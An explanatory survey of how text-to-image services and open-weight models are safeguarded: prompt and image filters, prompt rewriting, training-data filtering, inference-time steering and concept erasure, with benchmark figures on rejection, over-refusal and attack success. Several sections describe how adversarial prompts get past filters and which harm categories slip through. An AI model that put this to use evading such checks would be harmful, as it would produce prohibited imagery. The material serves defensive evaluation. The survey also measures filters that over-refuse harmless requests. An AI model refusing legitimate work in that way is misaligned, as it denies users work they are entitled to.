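# Safety mechanisms of closed and open text-to-image models: rejection rates and attack success

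## How image generators are safeguarded and scored

A text-to-image model is a program that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Companies offer these models inside chat assistants and through programming interfaces (APIs), and some developers publish models that anyone can download and run. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with the company's products. Some users ask for pictures that the developer forbids, such as sexual images of real people, and some innocent-sounding requests also produce forbidden pictures. Developers therefore add safeguards, which researchers measure using several rates with easily confused names.

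### From prompt to picture

Many text-to-image models are diffusion models or closely related flow-matching models. Both types start from random noise and apply a series of learned updates to produce an image (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *OPSD-Erase*).

The network learns the update from captioned pictures. Training software mixes a picture x₀ with noise ε to get x_t = α_t·x₀ + σ_t·ε, where t runs from 0 (the clean picture) to 1 (pure noise) and the weights α_t and σ_t set the proportions. A diffusion network typically receives the mixture, t and the caption, and estimates the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between that estimate and the real noise. A flow-matching network instead estimates a velocity v, the direction and rate at which the mixture changes as t changes. To generate a new picture, the program runs t backwards from 1 to 0. In the simplest flow-matching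 scheme, a step from time t to a slightly earlier time s is x_s = x_t + v·(s − t). Latent diffusion, the design behind the early Stable Diffusion models, takes these steps in a compressed version of the image and then expands the result into pixels.

A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers, which steer each update toward the kind of picture that accompanied similar text in training. Nothing in this procedure checks whether the picture is acceptable. The network has no list of forbidden words, so any such list must be added separately.

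The newer alternative is a multimodal language model that generates images. A language model writes by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. An image tokenizer converts an image into a sequence of codes, so the model can predict image tokens in the same way. *Annealed Relaxation of Speculative Decoding for Faster Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026) notes that a shared tokenizer lets a single model produce both text and images. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) distinguishes this native method from an indirect one, in which the language model acts as a controller and passes the request to a separate diffusion model. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for such systems, also mentions hybrid models that write text token by token and make images by diffusion.

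In March 2025, OpenAI moved to an image generator built into the GPT-4o language model, which its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) contrasts with the earlier DALL·E 3 series. The main consequence for safety is that a language model can change a request before any drawing starts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that reasons about the request, searches the web and develops a basic prompt into a detailed image. The instructions that guide the drawing may therefore differ a good deal from what the user typed.

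### Three places for a safeguard

A safeguard can act on the prompt, inside the model, or on the finished image. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of wrongly rejected prompts, sorts existing methods in much the same way.

A filter scores the prompt and blocks the request if the score is too high, or a rewriting step removes the offending part. If a service accepts uploaded photographs, the filter has to cover those as well. A separate program called a safety checker then looks for prohibited content in the finished image, and withholds the image or blacks it out if it finds any.

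Developers use a wider mix of methods at the middle place, the model itself. They can remove material from the training data, retrain the network to remove a concept, or leave the network unchanged and add a correction to each generation step. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) distinguishes methods that modify the model's weights, its trained parameters, from methods that steer the generation process. This distinction determines which safeguards remain in place after a public release.

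In a closed model, which users reach only through the developer's app or API, the developer controls all three places. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety document that accompanied that model, gives a typical arrangement:

1. Before training, classifiers help to keep harmful and sensitive material out of the data.
2. When a request arrives, a language model checks it against policy before the request reaches the image generator.
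3. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, examines all text and images going into the generator and can stop the job.
4. The same monitor examines the picture before the user sees it.

Users cannot remove or inspect any of these layers. The developer can tighten them at any time without changing the image model and can suspend the accounts of people who keep trying to bypass them. Some closed services give customers a little control. For example, FLUX1.1-Pro, one of the generators Cheng and colleagues tested, has an adjustable safety tolerance.

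An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download and run. Its developer controls only the model itself, and only until release. The developer can ship a safety checker with the model, as the makers of Stable Diffusion did, but the checker is separate code that runs on someone else's computer. Zheng and colleagues assume that an attacker will remove every external filter, along with any steering during generation, because steering is also code that the user can delete. Changes to the weights are included in the download, but a user who retrains the model could in principle restore the removed concept. For that reason, Zheng and colleagues leave retraining after release out of their analysis.

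Whoever runs the model controls the other two places. That may be a private user, a website that offers the model to its customers, or a research team. When Cheng and colleagues tested the open-weight Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, they switched on an external image checker themselves, and the rejections they counted for that model came from that checker.

### How a request can end

A teacher might ask for a painting of a battlefield hospital in 1916, with wounded soldiers. The request is legitimate but close to what most services prohibit as gore.

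Lee and colleagues separate two ways a system can reject a request. In a model-level refusal, the model writes a reply declining the task. In a system-level refusal, the surrounding software blocks the request and returns an error message or nothing. Cheng and colleagues also count a completely blacked-out image as a refusal. The system can reject a request before generating an image, or a checker can block the finished image. The user may be unable to tell which happened. Outside researchers usually can't tell either, so they don't learn whether the model itself would have drawn something harmful.

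If the generator returns an image, a judge, which may be a person or another AI model, decides whether it is harmful. Most policies would treat a ward with bandages and stretchers as harmless, while a close-up of open wounds might count as harmful. An image may be harmless because the generator understood the request and depicted it with restraint, or because it is bad at depicting hospitals. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* gives an extreme example: a model that had collapsed into producing noise could pass a yes-or-no test of harm and still be useless.

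The service may also alter the request without telling the teacher, who may never notice. It may rewrite the prompt so that the soldiers are resting instead of wounded, or a steering method may move the picture away from blood while the generator draws it. DALL·E 3 rewrites prompts automatically, and Cheng and colleagues had to suppress this feature to test their prompts as written. An altered request is usually counted as a harmless image, although the altered version can turn out harmful too. OpenAI, for instance, sorts the prompts in its own safety test into three outcomes (a safe image, a blocked one, and an unsafe one that would have reached the user), so a softened picture counts as safe.

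### Kinds of prompt and kinds of harm

An explicit harmful prompt openly asks for prohibited content, while a safe-looking prompt seems harmless but leads to a harmful image. This can happen by accident, because an ordinary phrase is ambiguous or the model learned an unfortunate association from its training data, or by design, when somebody words the prompt to get past a filter. Researchers call the deliberate kind adversarial, and many studies treat them separately. Cheng and colleagues exclude adversarial prompts because, they argue, these reflect misuse by people and don't belong in a study of excessive caution.

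Systems that accept images as input can be misused in more ways. Lee and colleagues point out that a harmless photograph and a harmless instruction can together produce a harmful picture, as can a series of innocent-looking edits. A filter that checks each input or edit separately is likely to miss the harm.

Harmless prompts that contain alarming words matter just as much for scoring. An example is a request for a picture of buildings blowing up in the video game Minecraft. Cheng and colleagues built their benchmark mainly from such prompts because keyword filters tend to block them.

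As for the harms themselves, most lists include the following:

- sexual content, including sexual images of real people and of children
- violence and gore
- self-harm
- hate and discrimination
- privacy violations
- copyright violations
- deception, such as faked photographs of real events

The lists of harm categories differ slightly. Cheng and colleagues use nine categories, including illegal activities and two kinds of privacy violation. OpenAI reports separately on extremism and political content but not on copyright. Deception is the hardest category to recognise by sight, because an image such as a forged receipt contains nothing shocking and does harm when somebody uses it. *FVH-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for this kind of functional harm. Cheng and colleagues state that no universal definition of a harmful prompt exists, so every score depends on the policy used to define harm.

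### The rates

The **rejection rate**, which many papers call the refusal rate, is the share of prompts for which the system returns no usable image for safety reasons. On harmless prompts, where every rejection is a mistake, it is called the **over-refusal rate**.

The **harmful-output rate** is the share of prompts that produce a harmful image. When the prompts are designed to get past the safeguards, this share is called the **attack success rate** (ASR).

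Cheng and colleagues use the **safe response rate** for the share of harmful prompts that end in either a rejection or a harmless image. It is always at least as high as the rejection rate. On the same set of prompts, the safe response rate and the harmful-output rate add up to 100%.

In a hypothetical test, a researcher submits 1,000 harmful prompts and asks for one image each. The system rejects 600 of them, draws harmless images for 300 and harmful images for 100.

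| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate | 600 of 1,000 prompts | 60% |
| Harmful-output rate | 100 of 1,000 prompts | 10% |
| Harmful share of images | 100 of 400 images | 25% |
| Safe response rate | 600 + 300 of 1,000 prompts | 90% |

If the researcher had written the prompts to evade the filters, the 10% would be an attack success rate. If all the prompts had been harmless, the 60% would be a poor over-refusal rate.

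The 10% and the 25% are based on the same hundred pictures. The 10% is the chance that a request gets a harmful result, and the 25% is the chance that a picture the system releases is harmful. The harmful-output rate equals the share of prompts not rejected multiplied by the harmful share of images, here 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10.

The harmful-output rate and the harmful share of images can also change by different amounts. Suppose the developer tightens the prompt filter so that it rejects 200 of the 300 prompts that used to give harmless images. The rejection rate rises to 80%. The system still produces the same 100 harmful images, so the harmful-output rate stays at 10%, but only 200 images remain, so the harmful share doubles to 50%. The stricter filter can therefore appear either to have no effect on harm or to double it, depending on which figure the researcher reports.

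Published work uses both bases, which is one reason rates from different papers are rarely comparable. *FVH-Bench* computes its refusal rate over all prompts and scores harm on the images the generators produced. Lee and colleagues define ASR as the fraction of generated outputs that their judges classify as harmful, but average their separate severity score over all prompts, counting each refusal as zero. In the invented test, a reader who mixed the two bases by adding the 60% to the 25% would conclude that 15% of the prompts gave harmless images, when the real figure is 30%.

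None of these numbers measure whether the system silently altered prompts. If it had rewritten 120 of the 300 prompts that gave harmless images, every figure in the table would be the same.

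## Filters on the prompt and on the finished image

Developers build filters from word lists, small trained networks or large language models, and each kind makes different mistakes. Two services with the same rejection rate may therefore reject quite different requests.

### Measuring a filter's mistakes

To test a filter, researchers need harmful items and harmless items that people have labelled beforehand. They then calculate three figures:

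- **Recall** is the share of harmful items that the filter blocks.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless items that it blocks.
- **Precision** is the share of blocked items that really are harmful.

If a prompt filter is a service's only safeguard, its recall equals the service's rejection rate on harmful prompts, and its false positive rate equals the over-refusal rate. Many papers also report an F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as F1 = 2PR / (P + R). F1 is close to 1 only when precision and recall are both high.

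In *JailbreakDiffBench* (2025), Jin, Weng and colleagues ran twelve prompt checkers on 10,000 harmless prompts from real users and 5,750 harmful prompts, 2,000 of which came from a published attack. The last column of the table gives recall on two versions of those attack prompts.

| Prompt checker | Kind | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | Recall on attack prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-Word-Matcher | word list | 16% | 1.6% | 0.26 | 13–14% |
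| DistilRoBERTa checker | trained classifier | 41% | 1.1% | 0.57 | 77–79% |
| DistilBERT checker | trained classifier | 63% | 2.2% | 0.76 | 95–98% |
| NSFW-Text-Classifier | trained classifier | 83% | 14.6% | 0.80 | 94–98% |
| Azure Text Moderation | commercial service | 32% | 0.2% | 0.49 | 58–63% |
| OpenAI Omni-Moderation | commercial service | 44% | 0.1% | 0.61 | 70–71% |
| Google Text Moderation | commercial service | 76% | 9.6% | 0.79 | 77–84% |
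| Llama-Guard-3 | language model | 0% | 0% | 0 | not given |
| GPT-4o-mini | language model | 84% | 13.8% | 0.81 | 88–99% |
| GPT-4o-mini with examples | language model | 77% | 6.7% | 0.81 | 84–97% |
| GPT-4o | language model | 91% | 54.8% | 0.63 | 88–99% |
| GPT-4o with examples | language model | 87% | 28.7% | 0.73 | 86–97% |

Precision, and therefore F1, depends on the share of harmful prompts in the test. Here that share is 37%, and GPT-4o-mini with examples has a precision of 87%. If 1% of requests were harmful, which is probably closer to the rate on a public service, 10,000 requests would include 100 harmful ones. The same checker would block 77 of those and about 660 of the 9,900 harmless requests, so only about 10% of its blocks would be correct. OpenAI's moderation service would block 44 of the harmful requests and about 14 of the harmless ones. At OpenAI's figure of 4 billion images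 a week, even the moderation service's 0.14% false positive rate would mean more than 5 million wrongly blocked requests a week, if every request were harmless and asked for one image.

Recall also depends on the labels. Jin and colleagues had people relabel I2P, a widely used collection of supposedly harmful prompts, and 36.3% of it turned out to be safe or irrelevant to image safety. Under the old labels, a filter would have lost recall for correctly letting those prompts through. Five annotators assigned the new labels, according to the supplement to *JailbreakDiffBench*. They judged each item separately, at least three had to agree, and they discussed any item without such a majority.

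### Word lists

A blocklist program blocks any prompt that contains a word or phrase on a list of forbidden terms. The check takes about a millisecond, and anybody can see afterwards which term caused the block. But because the program doesn't assess meaning, it blocks harmless prompts that contain a listed term and passes harmful ones that don't.

The word list in the table missed five out of six harmful prompts. It caught 47% of the prompts about abuse but only 6% of those about disinformation, which has no distinctive vocabulary. The list blocked only 1.6% of harmless prompts, which doesn't support Jin and colleagues' claim that keyword matching produces many false positives. But those prompts were a filtered sample of ordinary requests, and the list would probably block far more in a set of harmless prompts full of alarming words, like the one Cheng and colleagues built.

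A keyword list can score much higher when it is built from the same prompts it is tested on. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, a benchmark of 6,432 harmful prompts, found existing lists too narrow and made their own. They had GPT-4o extract keywords from the benchmark's prompts and, for most categories, kept the 20 most frequent. For political figures, logos and cartoon characters, they listed every name that appeared. This list detected 92.9% of the prompts. In two categories, bloody content and drug crime, a single keyword caught about 90%.

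A list drawn from a set of prompts will do well on those same prompts, so the 92.9% is weak evidence of how the list would perform on new requests with different names and wording.

### Trained text classifiers

A text classifier is a small neural network trained on labelled prompts. It splits the prompt into tokens, turns them into a vector (a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text) and calculates a score from it, usually between 0 and 1. The filter blocks the prompt if the score reaches a threshold the developer chose. A classifier can therefore flag a prompt that contains no forbidden word. It still takes only about 20 to 30 milliseconds.

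A classifier's errors depend on its training data. Many public classifiers learned to recognise "not safe for work" (NSFW) material, which is mostly sexual. In the test by Jin and colleagues, the DistilBERT checker caught 76% of sexual prompts but 23% of those about illegal activities, and the DistilRoBERTa checker caught 68% and 3%. The best of the three classifiers caught 45% of copyright prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested a classifier with the same name as the NSFW-Text-Classifier in the table, and it stopped nearly all pornographic prompts but let through most of those for logos and cartoon characters.

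The commercial moderation services in the table also score text. They are general tools for checking what people post or type, and the filters inside the companies' image generators may perform quite differently.

A low recall can come from a poor classifier or from a high threshold. Researchers distinguish these causes using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. OpenAI's moderation service has the highest AUROC of the twelve checkers, 0.93, although it blocked fewer than half of the harmful prompts. A lower threshold would therefore have caught many more, but also produced more false positives.

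### Language models that read the request

The third kind of prompt filter uses a language model to judge the user's prompt against a written policy. The supplement to *JailbreakDiffBench* reproduces the instructions for GPT-4o, which describe nine kinds of prohibited content, from hate to copyright infringement, and require a one-word answer, "safe" or "unsafe". A developer can cover a new kind of harm by editing the policy, without training anything.

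This approach catches more kinds of unsafe prompts than the trained classifiers. GPT-4o caught 88% of the copyright prompts and 94% of those about disinformation, while OpenAI's moderation service caught 5% and 16%. But GPT-4o also blocked more than half of the harmless prompts, so most of the prompts it blocked were harmless. The policy text may be part of the cause. Read literally, it rules out many ordinary requests for pictures, because it counts any reference to a political figure or a famous individual as unsafe, along with famous characters and brand logos.

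Adding a few labelled examples to the instructions cut GPT-4o's false positive rate from 55% to 29%, while recall fell by only four points. The smaller GPT-4o-mini had a higher F1 score than GPT-4o with or without examples. This suggests that a more capable model is not necessarily a better filter, at least when it applies a broad policy literally.

Llama-Guard-3, a language model that Meta trained specifically for moderation, blocked nothing in this test because no prompt scored above its threshold. Its scores still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones somewhat better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.66. It was slow, taking about 1.4 seconds per prompt. Jin and colleagues suggest using large models to write training data for small classifiers, which would keep the computation needed for each check low.

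### Rewriting the prompt

In a rewriting step, a language model turns the request into a new prompt instead of approving or rejecting it. In principle, this spares a user with a mostly legitimate request from an outright rejection. But the new prompt may still produce a harmful image, or omit something harmless that the user wanted. Cheng and colleagues tested rewriting as a remedy for wrongful rejections.

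OpenAI retired DALL·E 3, the best-known example of automatic prompt rewriting, on May 12, 2026. *Create image*, the reference page for OpenAI's image API, still lists a field for a revised prompt in the API's response format. When the service fills in that field, outside researchers can compare the user's prompt with the one the generator received.

The clearest figures on rewriting come from ChatGPT Images 2.0, whose thinking mode uses a model that OpenAI trained to turn harmful requests into safe ones. OpenAI ran the same prompts, all written to produce prohibited images, in instant mode and thinking mode, and an automated judge labelled the pictures before any filtering. In instant mode, 22.0% of the pictures violated the policy, compared with 6.7% in thinking mode.

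The prompt and image filters together caught 96.1% of the violating pictures in instant mode but only 87.5% in thinking mode, presumably because the rewriting had already dealt with many of the obvious cases. After filtering, violating pictures made up 0.9% of everything generated in instant mode and 0.8% in thinking mode. Comparing only the filters' recall would therefore make thinking mode look less safe than instant mode.

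### Classifying the finished picture

An image classifier works much like a text classifier. A network f turns the picture x into a vector z = f(x), so that similar pictures get similar vectors. Many filters use CLIP for this step, which OpenAI trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. A small layer then calculates a score such as s = σ(w·z + b), where the weights w and the constant b are learned from labelled pictures and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. The filter blocks the picture if s reaches a threshold τ. A lower τ catches more harmful pictures but also blocks more harmless ones. Other checkers, including the one that came with early versions of Stable Diffusion, compare z with stored vectors for forbidden concepts and block the picture if it is too similar to any of them.

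Newer filters show the picture to a multimodal language model together with a written policy, and get a verdict in words. Jin and colleagues tested both kinds on 6,000 harmless and 5,439 harmful generated pictures from ten image models:

| Image checker | Kind | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | multimodal language model | 86% | 2.9% | 0.91 |
| Finetuned Multihead Detector | trained classifier | 55% | 5.8% | 0.68 |
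| Multihead Detector | trained classifier | 54% | 4.2% | 0.68 |
| LlavaGuard | multimodal language model | 45% | 4.1% | 0.60 |
| Q16 | trained classifier | 41% | 6.4% | 0.55 |
| Azure Image Moderation | commercial service | 21% | 0.1% | 0.35 |
| OpenAI Omni-Moderation | commercial service | 4% | 0.3% | 0.08 |

GPT-4o blocked many harmless prompts, but it was easily the best at classifying pictures. It had an advantage because its instructions described the same categories of harm as the annotators' guidelines. A commercial service with a different policy loses recall wherever that policy disagrees with the guidelines, even if the service works as intended. OpenAI's moderation service had an AUROC of 0.50 on these pictures, the same as guessing, so no choice of threshold would have helped. LlavaGuard took more than 12 seconds per picture, compared with about 0.2 seconds for the trained classifiers.

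The advantage of an image filter is that the wording of the prompt does not affect it. If an innocent phrase leads the generator to draw a naked person, the classifier can still detect the nudity in the picture. In the instant-mode test of ChatGPT Images 2.0, the image filter caught 129 violating pictures whose prompts had passed the prompt filter.

Checking the image without the prompt is also a weakness when the harm depends on context the image doesn't show. A photograph of two people exchanging a package may show a drug deal or a birthday present. A realistic portrait may be a deepfake or an approved advertisement, and it is impossible to tell which from the pixels alone. Detectors also do badly on functional harms such as forged documents.

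Zhang and colleagues asked six multimodal models to identify harmful pictures. Given only general definitions of the harmful categories, the models recognised between 2% and 5% of the pictures of illegal trade. When the researchers told them which visual elements made the pictures harmful for that particular prompt, recognition rose to between 57% and 88%. So the models could mostly see the relevant objects but didn't connect them with the general definitions. A working filter would not have this help, because the descriptions came from people who had already looked at harmful pictures for each prompt.

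### OpenAI's filter layers

OpenAI's current services combine most of these methods. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, OpenAI described the first check as a set of safety classifiers. By September, with Images 2.5, it had switched to language-model checks at that stage and added a joint analysis of the uploaded picture and the prompt to detect malicious edits. In both versions, the safety reasoning model does the later checks.

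OpenAI measured how far the layers overlap. The instant-mode test produced 3,112 pictures, and the judge, by a consensus of ten verdicts, found that 685 of them broke the rules. The filters would have dealt with those 685 pictures as follows:

| Caught by | Pictures | Share of violating pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Both the prompt layer and the image layer | 469 | 68.5% |
| The image layer only | 129 | 18.8% |
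| The prompt layer only | 60 | 8.8% |
| Neither | 27 | 3.9% |

If the two layers made mistakes independently, both would have missed about 20 of the pictures. Both actually missed 27, which suggests that some requests are hard for both layers. Using two layers still helps, since the image layer alone would have missed 87 pictures.

These figures measure recall on adversarial prompts that OpenAI wrote. The company gives no false positive rate for the two layers, so the test does not show how many legitimate requests they block.

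With Sunburst, the larger of the two Images 2.5 models, 89.1% of sexual prompts and 9.2% of political prompts ended in a block. Most political prompts led to pictures that the judge considered safe. Overall, 1.09% of prompts would have shown the user an unsafe picture, and the share was highest for violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, at 2.86%. OpenAI reports no statistically significant difference in that share from Images 2.0, which had a rate of 1.64% in this test. That is about twice the rate in the Images 2.0 system card, so readers can't safely compare figures from different cards.

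Some forbidden images are harmful because of the text in them, and an ordinary NSFW classifier would probably not flag a neatly drawn diagram. A biological weapons expert who examined infographics from Images 2.0 found a few accurate enough that they might help a novice. OpenAI therefore wrote a version of its biological policy for images and tested the safety model on 772 images of this type. It reports that the model performed comparably to its text filters but does not give the numbers.

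Developers who use the image API can choose between two moderation settings, neither of which turns moderation off. The default is "auto", which OpenAI described as standard filtering when it introduced gpt-image-1, its first model with this option. The other, "low", filters less strictly, but OpenAI does not specify which categories or thresholds it relaxes. Developers can also attach a stable identifier for each of their users, which helps OpenAI trace abuse to one person behind a shared account.

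The "low" setting doesn't guarantee fewer rejections than the ChatGPT app. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complained that gpt-image-2 had rejected a request for six pictures under "low" and returned only an error message, although ChatGPT always fulfilled the request. This is a single complaint, but it is a good reason for researchers to state whether they tested the app or the API, and with which setting.

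### Five filters on the same prompts

Zhang and colleagues directly compared prompt filters and image filters. They tested five filters, one at a time, on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old open-weight model: their keyword list, a text classifier, an NSFW image classifier, Q16 (an image classifier for a wider range of offensive content), and a combination of all four. The model generated two images for each prompt, and the prompt counted as harmful if a judge found at least one of them harmful. None of the prompts were disguised. The table gives the harmful-output rate, in percent.

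| Category | No filter | Keywords | Text classifier | NSFW image classifier | Q16 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 98 | 2 | 1 | 17 | 83 | 0 |
| Borderline pornography | 92 | 1 | 7 | 11 | 84 | 0 |
| Weapons and conflict | 85 | 22 | 11 | 82 | 37 | 18 |
| Bloody content | 68 | 12 | 26 | 67 | 18 | 11 |
| Terrifying content | 85 | 22 | 28 | 84 | 25 | 18 |
| Other disturbing content | 79 | 29 | 39 | 79 | 37 | 26 |
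| Drug crime | 74 | 1 | 3 | 73 | 25 | 1 |
| Illegal trade | 53 | 2 | 24 | 49 | 47 | 1 |
| Theft and robbery | 73 | 5 | 9 | 68 | 26 | 1 |
| Other illegal content | 64 | 28 | 28 | 63 | 46 | 11 |
| Logos | 74 | 2 | 63 | 74 | 72 | 2 |
| Cartoon characters | 83 | 3 | 59 | 82 | 79 | 3 |
| Political figures | 91 | 18 | 31 | 91 | 76 | 18 |
| Political metaphor | 89 | 19 | 17 | 88 | 60 | 15 |
| Average | 79 | 12 | 25 | 66 | 51 | 9 |

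The paper reports an average of 17% for the text classifier, but the fourteen categories average 25%. The 17% matches the entry for political metaphor and is probably a copying error. The 11% for weapons also looks doubtful, because a combined filter that blocks whenever any of its members does could not leave a higher rate of 18%.

The NSFW image classifier removed most of the pornography and hardly anything else, while Q16, the other image classifier, did almost the reverse. The NSFW classifier had no effect on logos. An operator who tested it only on sexual prompts would wrongly conclude that the model was well protected.

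Zhang and colleagues conclude that risks are generally easier to detect in prompts than in pictures, but their test favours prompt filters in three ways. First, the keyword list came from the test prompts. Second, GPT-4o had polished most of the prompts to state the harmful content clearly, which makes it easier for a text filter to detect. Third, a prompt filter has to catch only the prompt, whereas an image filter has to catch every harmful picture of the two made from it. If both pictures are harmful and the filter has an independent 80% chance of catching each, it catches both only 64% of the time. The comparison is sound evidence about clearly worded requests but weak evidence about vague or misleading ones.

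The comparison also used only harmful prompts, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 0% in every row. The keyword list contains the name of every political figure in the benchmark, and would presumably block a request for a respectful portrait of any of them. It scored 2% for logos, but may also block any request for a picture of a shop front that names the brand. Without a set of harmless prompts, we can't tell whether the combined filter reached 9% by distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or by blocking indiscriminately.

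### The filters under attack

The filters rank differently against prompts designed to evade them. Zhang and colleagues tested five published attacks. The keyword list, the best single filter on plain requests, let through a large share of the harmful pictures from one attack. The text classifier was the most effective filter against that attack, but other attacks got past it. Combining all the filters helped, but some harmful pictures still got through.

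In the test by Jin and colleagues, most of the trained classifiers and commercial services caught a larger share of the attack prompts than of the plain harmful ones. For instance, the DistilBERT checker caught at least 95% of the attack prompts, while its recall on the plain ones works out to about 46%. All the attack prompts came from one source, so these results show robustness only to prompts from that source.

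Jin and colleagues then tested a full pipeline, in which GPT-4o-mini checked prompts and the Multihead Detector checked images, by running five attacks against seven open-weight models. Two of the attacks got between 50% and 59% of their prompts past both filters, but their attack success rate was only between 2% and 8% because most of the resulting images were harmless.

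## Safeguards inside the model

Developers can filter prompts and finished pictures, and they can also build safeguards into the generator. Training it to refuse requests raises the rejection rate. The other methods change the training data, the weights or the generation steps, and can lower the harmful-output rate while the rejection rate stays at zero.

### Filtering the training data

According to *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022), the first Stable Diffusion models were trained on more than two billion captioned web pictures, including those the dataset's creators had marked as inappropriate. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, the developers removed pictures with a high NSFW score and trained a new model. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared versions 1.4 and 2.0 on the 4,703 prompts of I2P. A nudity detector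 found 796 pictures with exposed body parts from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. Version 2.0 also has a different text encoder, so filtering may not account for the whole drop.

Some forbidden material always gets past the filters applied to training data. *Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson et al., 2025) points out that a filter that searches captions misses any picture whose caption doesn't name what it shows. Even a perfect filter may not be enough, because a generator can combine two things it has only seen separately. For this reason, child-safety organisations such as Thorn recommend removing all images of children, not just abuse images, from training sets that contain adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow such recommendations.

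*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing images of children from training data prevents a model from generating such material. The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94% of the images of children, which would leave millions in a dataset of billions. The researchers then trained image generators from scratch on filtered data. For legal and ethical reasons, they used a harmless substitute for abuse imagery, a picture of a child wearing glasses.

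One measure of protection is the number of attempts an attacker needs. If each attempt produces a harmful output with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of success, an attacker needs 29 attempts at r = 10% and 59 at r = 5%. Halving the harmful-output rate therefore only about doubles the number of attempts a persistent attacker needs.

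Filtering made the substitute picture harder to obtain, and the children in the pictures looked at least six years older. But at most 12 prompts were still enough to produce the picture with high probability. The filtered models also had trouble drawing playgrounds, and drew fewer young women when the prompt asked for a woman or a mother. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current child filtering gives limited protection in closed models and no protection in open-weight models, because users can retrain open-weight models. The test sets were much smaller than commercial ones, and glasses are only a stand-in, so the exact number of prompts needed may differ in real systems.

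Removing every person from the training data appears to work better, though few customers would want the resulting generator. Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier model trained this way, whose developers could not get it to produce any pictures of people.

### Steering the picture as it forms

Schramowski and colleagues introduced a method that needs no new training. It builds on classifier-free guidance, the usual way of making a diffusion model follow its prompt. At each step, the model estimates the noise in the unfinished picture z twice, once without the prompt, ε(z), and once with it, ε(z, p). The program then exaggerates the difference:

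ε̃ = ε(z) + s_g · [ε(z, p) − ε(z)]

The guidance scale s_g sets how strongly the prompt influences the picture. Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third estimate, ε(z, S), where S is a list of 20 unwanted things such as violence, nudity and weapons. It subtracts a safety term γ inside the brackets:

ε̄ = ε(z) + s_g · [ε(z, p) − ε(z) − γ]

γ = μ · [ε(z, S) − ε(z)] + s_m · ν

The parts of γ work as follows:

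- **ε(z, S) − ε(z)** is the direction in which the unwanted list would pull the picture. Subtracting it pushes the picture the other way.
- **μ** decides where to push and how hard. For each element of the picture, the program calculates ε(z, p) − ε(z, S). If the result is below a threshold λ, μ is the size of that difference times a safety scale s_S, up to a maximum of 1. Otherwise μ is 0 and the element stays as it was. (The printed formula has "max" where the accompanying explanation requires "min".)
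- **ν** is a running average of earlier values of γ, and s_m is its weight. It strengthens the correction where the program has been pushing in the same direction for several steps.

The program applies γ only after δ warm-up steps, so that the overall composition can form first. A long warm-up limits the correction to details.

The researchers made ten pictures for each I2P prompt and counted a picture as inappropriate if either the Q16 classifier or a nudity detector flagged it. They also measured image quality using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated pictures with real ones and is lower when quality is better.

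| Setting | Warm-up δ | Scale s_S | Threshold λ | Inappropriate pictures | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | – | 39% | 14.4 |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 29% | 15.8 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 19% | 16.9 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 13% | 18.3 |
| Maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1 | 9% | 18.8 |

A simpler technique, which replaces the empty prompt with the list of unwanted content, reached 18%. Schramowski and colleagues believe that most of the remaining 9% are false alarms. But the classifiers also miss harmful pictures, and Q16 missed more than half of them in the test by Jin and colleagues. The drop from 39% to 9% is therefore better evidence than either figure alone.

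The effect on quality is also uncertain. In a user study, participants rated the steered images at least as good as the originals about 60% of the time. That figure includes ties, so it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that users slightly preferred the steered images. When Gandikota and colleagues repeated the FID measurement, they got 25.3 for the maximum setting, much worse than the published 18.8.

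Steering only works if the model has learned the concepts it should avoid. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advise against removing all inappropriate pictures from the training data. But when they applied steering to Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, the combination reduced inappropriate content more than either method alone.

### Erasing a concept from the weights

Because users of an open-weight model can delete steering code, Gandikota and colleagues put the same idea into the weights. They wanted a new model that draws a picture x less often the more strongly the old model associates it with a concept c:

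P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

Here η sets the strength of the erasure. Taking logarithms, applying Bayes' rule and rewriting the result as noise estimates gives a training target for the new model:

ε_new(x_t, c) ← ε_old(x_t) − η · [ε_old(x_t, c) − ε_old(x_t)]

The right-hand side applies guidance in reverse. During training, the model being edited generates a partly denoised image of the concept. A frozen copy of the original model estimates the noise in that image with and without the concept's name, and training combines the two estimates into the target. After 1,000 such updates, naming the concept steers the model away from it. The method requires only a word or phrase for the concept and no supplied images.

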